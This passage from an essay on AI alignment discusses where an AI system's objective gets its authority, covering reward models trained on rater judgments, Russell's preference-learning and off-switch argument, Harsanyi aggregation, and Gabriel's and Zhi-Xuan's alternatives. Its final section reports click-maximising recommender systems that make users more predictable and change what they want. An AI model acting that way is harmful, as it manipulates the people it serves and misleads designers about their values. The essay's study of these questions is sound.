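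Even with a better rule, it may be unclear what the raters' choices express. In one widely used dataset, raters picked the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases, a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments did so in 52%, and a model trained on both did so in 25%. The raters were never asked to weigh helpfulness against harm, so the 25% figure doesn't measure how much harm they would accept for more helpful answers.

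### Where the target gets its authority

Russell is the best-known defender of inferring people's preferences from their behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what they are, and that human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is meant to keep the machine under control. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine is doing something she doesn't want, so it has a reason to let her switch it off.

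Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how much this inference depends on the machine's initial assumptions. If the machine started by considering a rational Nora who likes trains and an anti-rational Nora who dislikes them equally likely, watching her would never change those odds. Russell's framework can include the missing assumptions in the probabilities the machine initially assigns to each possible set of preferences, but the machine can't learn those assumptions from behavior.

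Russell doesn't need humanity to have preferences of its own. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes his suggestion that machines could learn billions of separate models, one for each person. For Russell, a population's behavior is therefore evidence of what its members want. He regards the question of how to weigh their conflicting preferences as open. One answer draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone's preferences, and the machine's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, everyone has the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must have the form

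U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where each *Uᵢ* is one person's utility and each *wᵢ* is a fixed weight. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Nor does it remove the incentive to mislead the machine. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study whether people will mislead it less if they have to do so by choosing options that are worse for themselves.

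Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds it unclear why the preferences people reveal should have any "weight or authority" over what AI systems do. People sometimes choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, or expect little because they have never had much. He notes that an observer could construct a utility function for a collective as well as an individual, but thinks no amount of data about what people do can settle what an AI system ought to do. He would accept behavior as weak evidence of people's happiness or autonomy.

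Gabriel looks to fair procedures to give AI objectives the authority that a population's behavior can't. People with different moral views might already agree on some principles, such as basic human rights. They might ask what principles they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Or they might combine their views through voting and discussion. Each procedure has difficulties, such as the limits Arrow's theorem places on some forms of voting.

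Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject preferences as the target, but they use the data differently. They argue that raters who judge whether a response is helpful or harmless are applying a standard for good assistants rather than reporting what they personally want, so their answers are evidence of what the standard requires. If most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should do it, because the people who wrote the stories have a claim too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate its standards, and they doubt that a single system should serve the combined preferences of humanity.

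However, standards often don't settle which response is better. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favor neither response in a substantial share of rating decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that raters have too much unexamined freedom in such cases. If one rater thinks a worried patient needs reassurance and another thinks she needs the full facts, their ratings reflect their own priorities as well as the agreed standard.

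These positions would all derive any authority a population's goal had from the population's individual members, not from the fact that the goal belongs to the population as a whole. Russell appeals to what individuals prefer, Gabriel to principles they could fairly accept, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to standards they would agree on.

### Behavior that AI has shaped

AI systems can also change the behavior that designers hope to learn from. Russell argues that programs that choose social media posts to maximize clicks will learn to make their users more predictable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if the only test is whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by changing what they want.

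Suppose a news app shows angry headlines to a million people, and after a year they click on little else. A reward function fitted to that year's clicks would imply that the population values anger and that the app serves people well. The developers could use only clicks from before the app's release, but they would miss changes in people's interests that happened for good reasons, such as taking more interest in local news after a flood.
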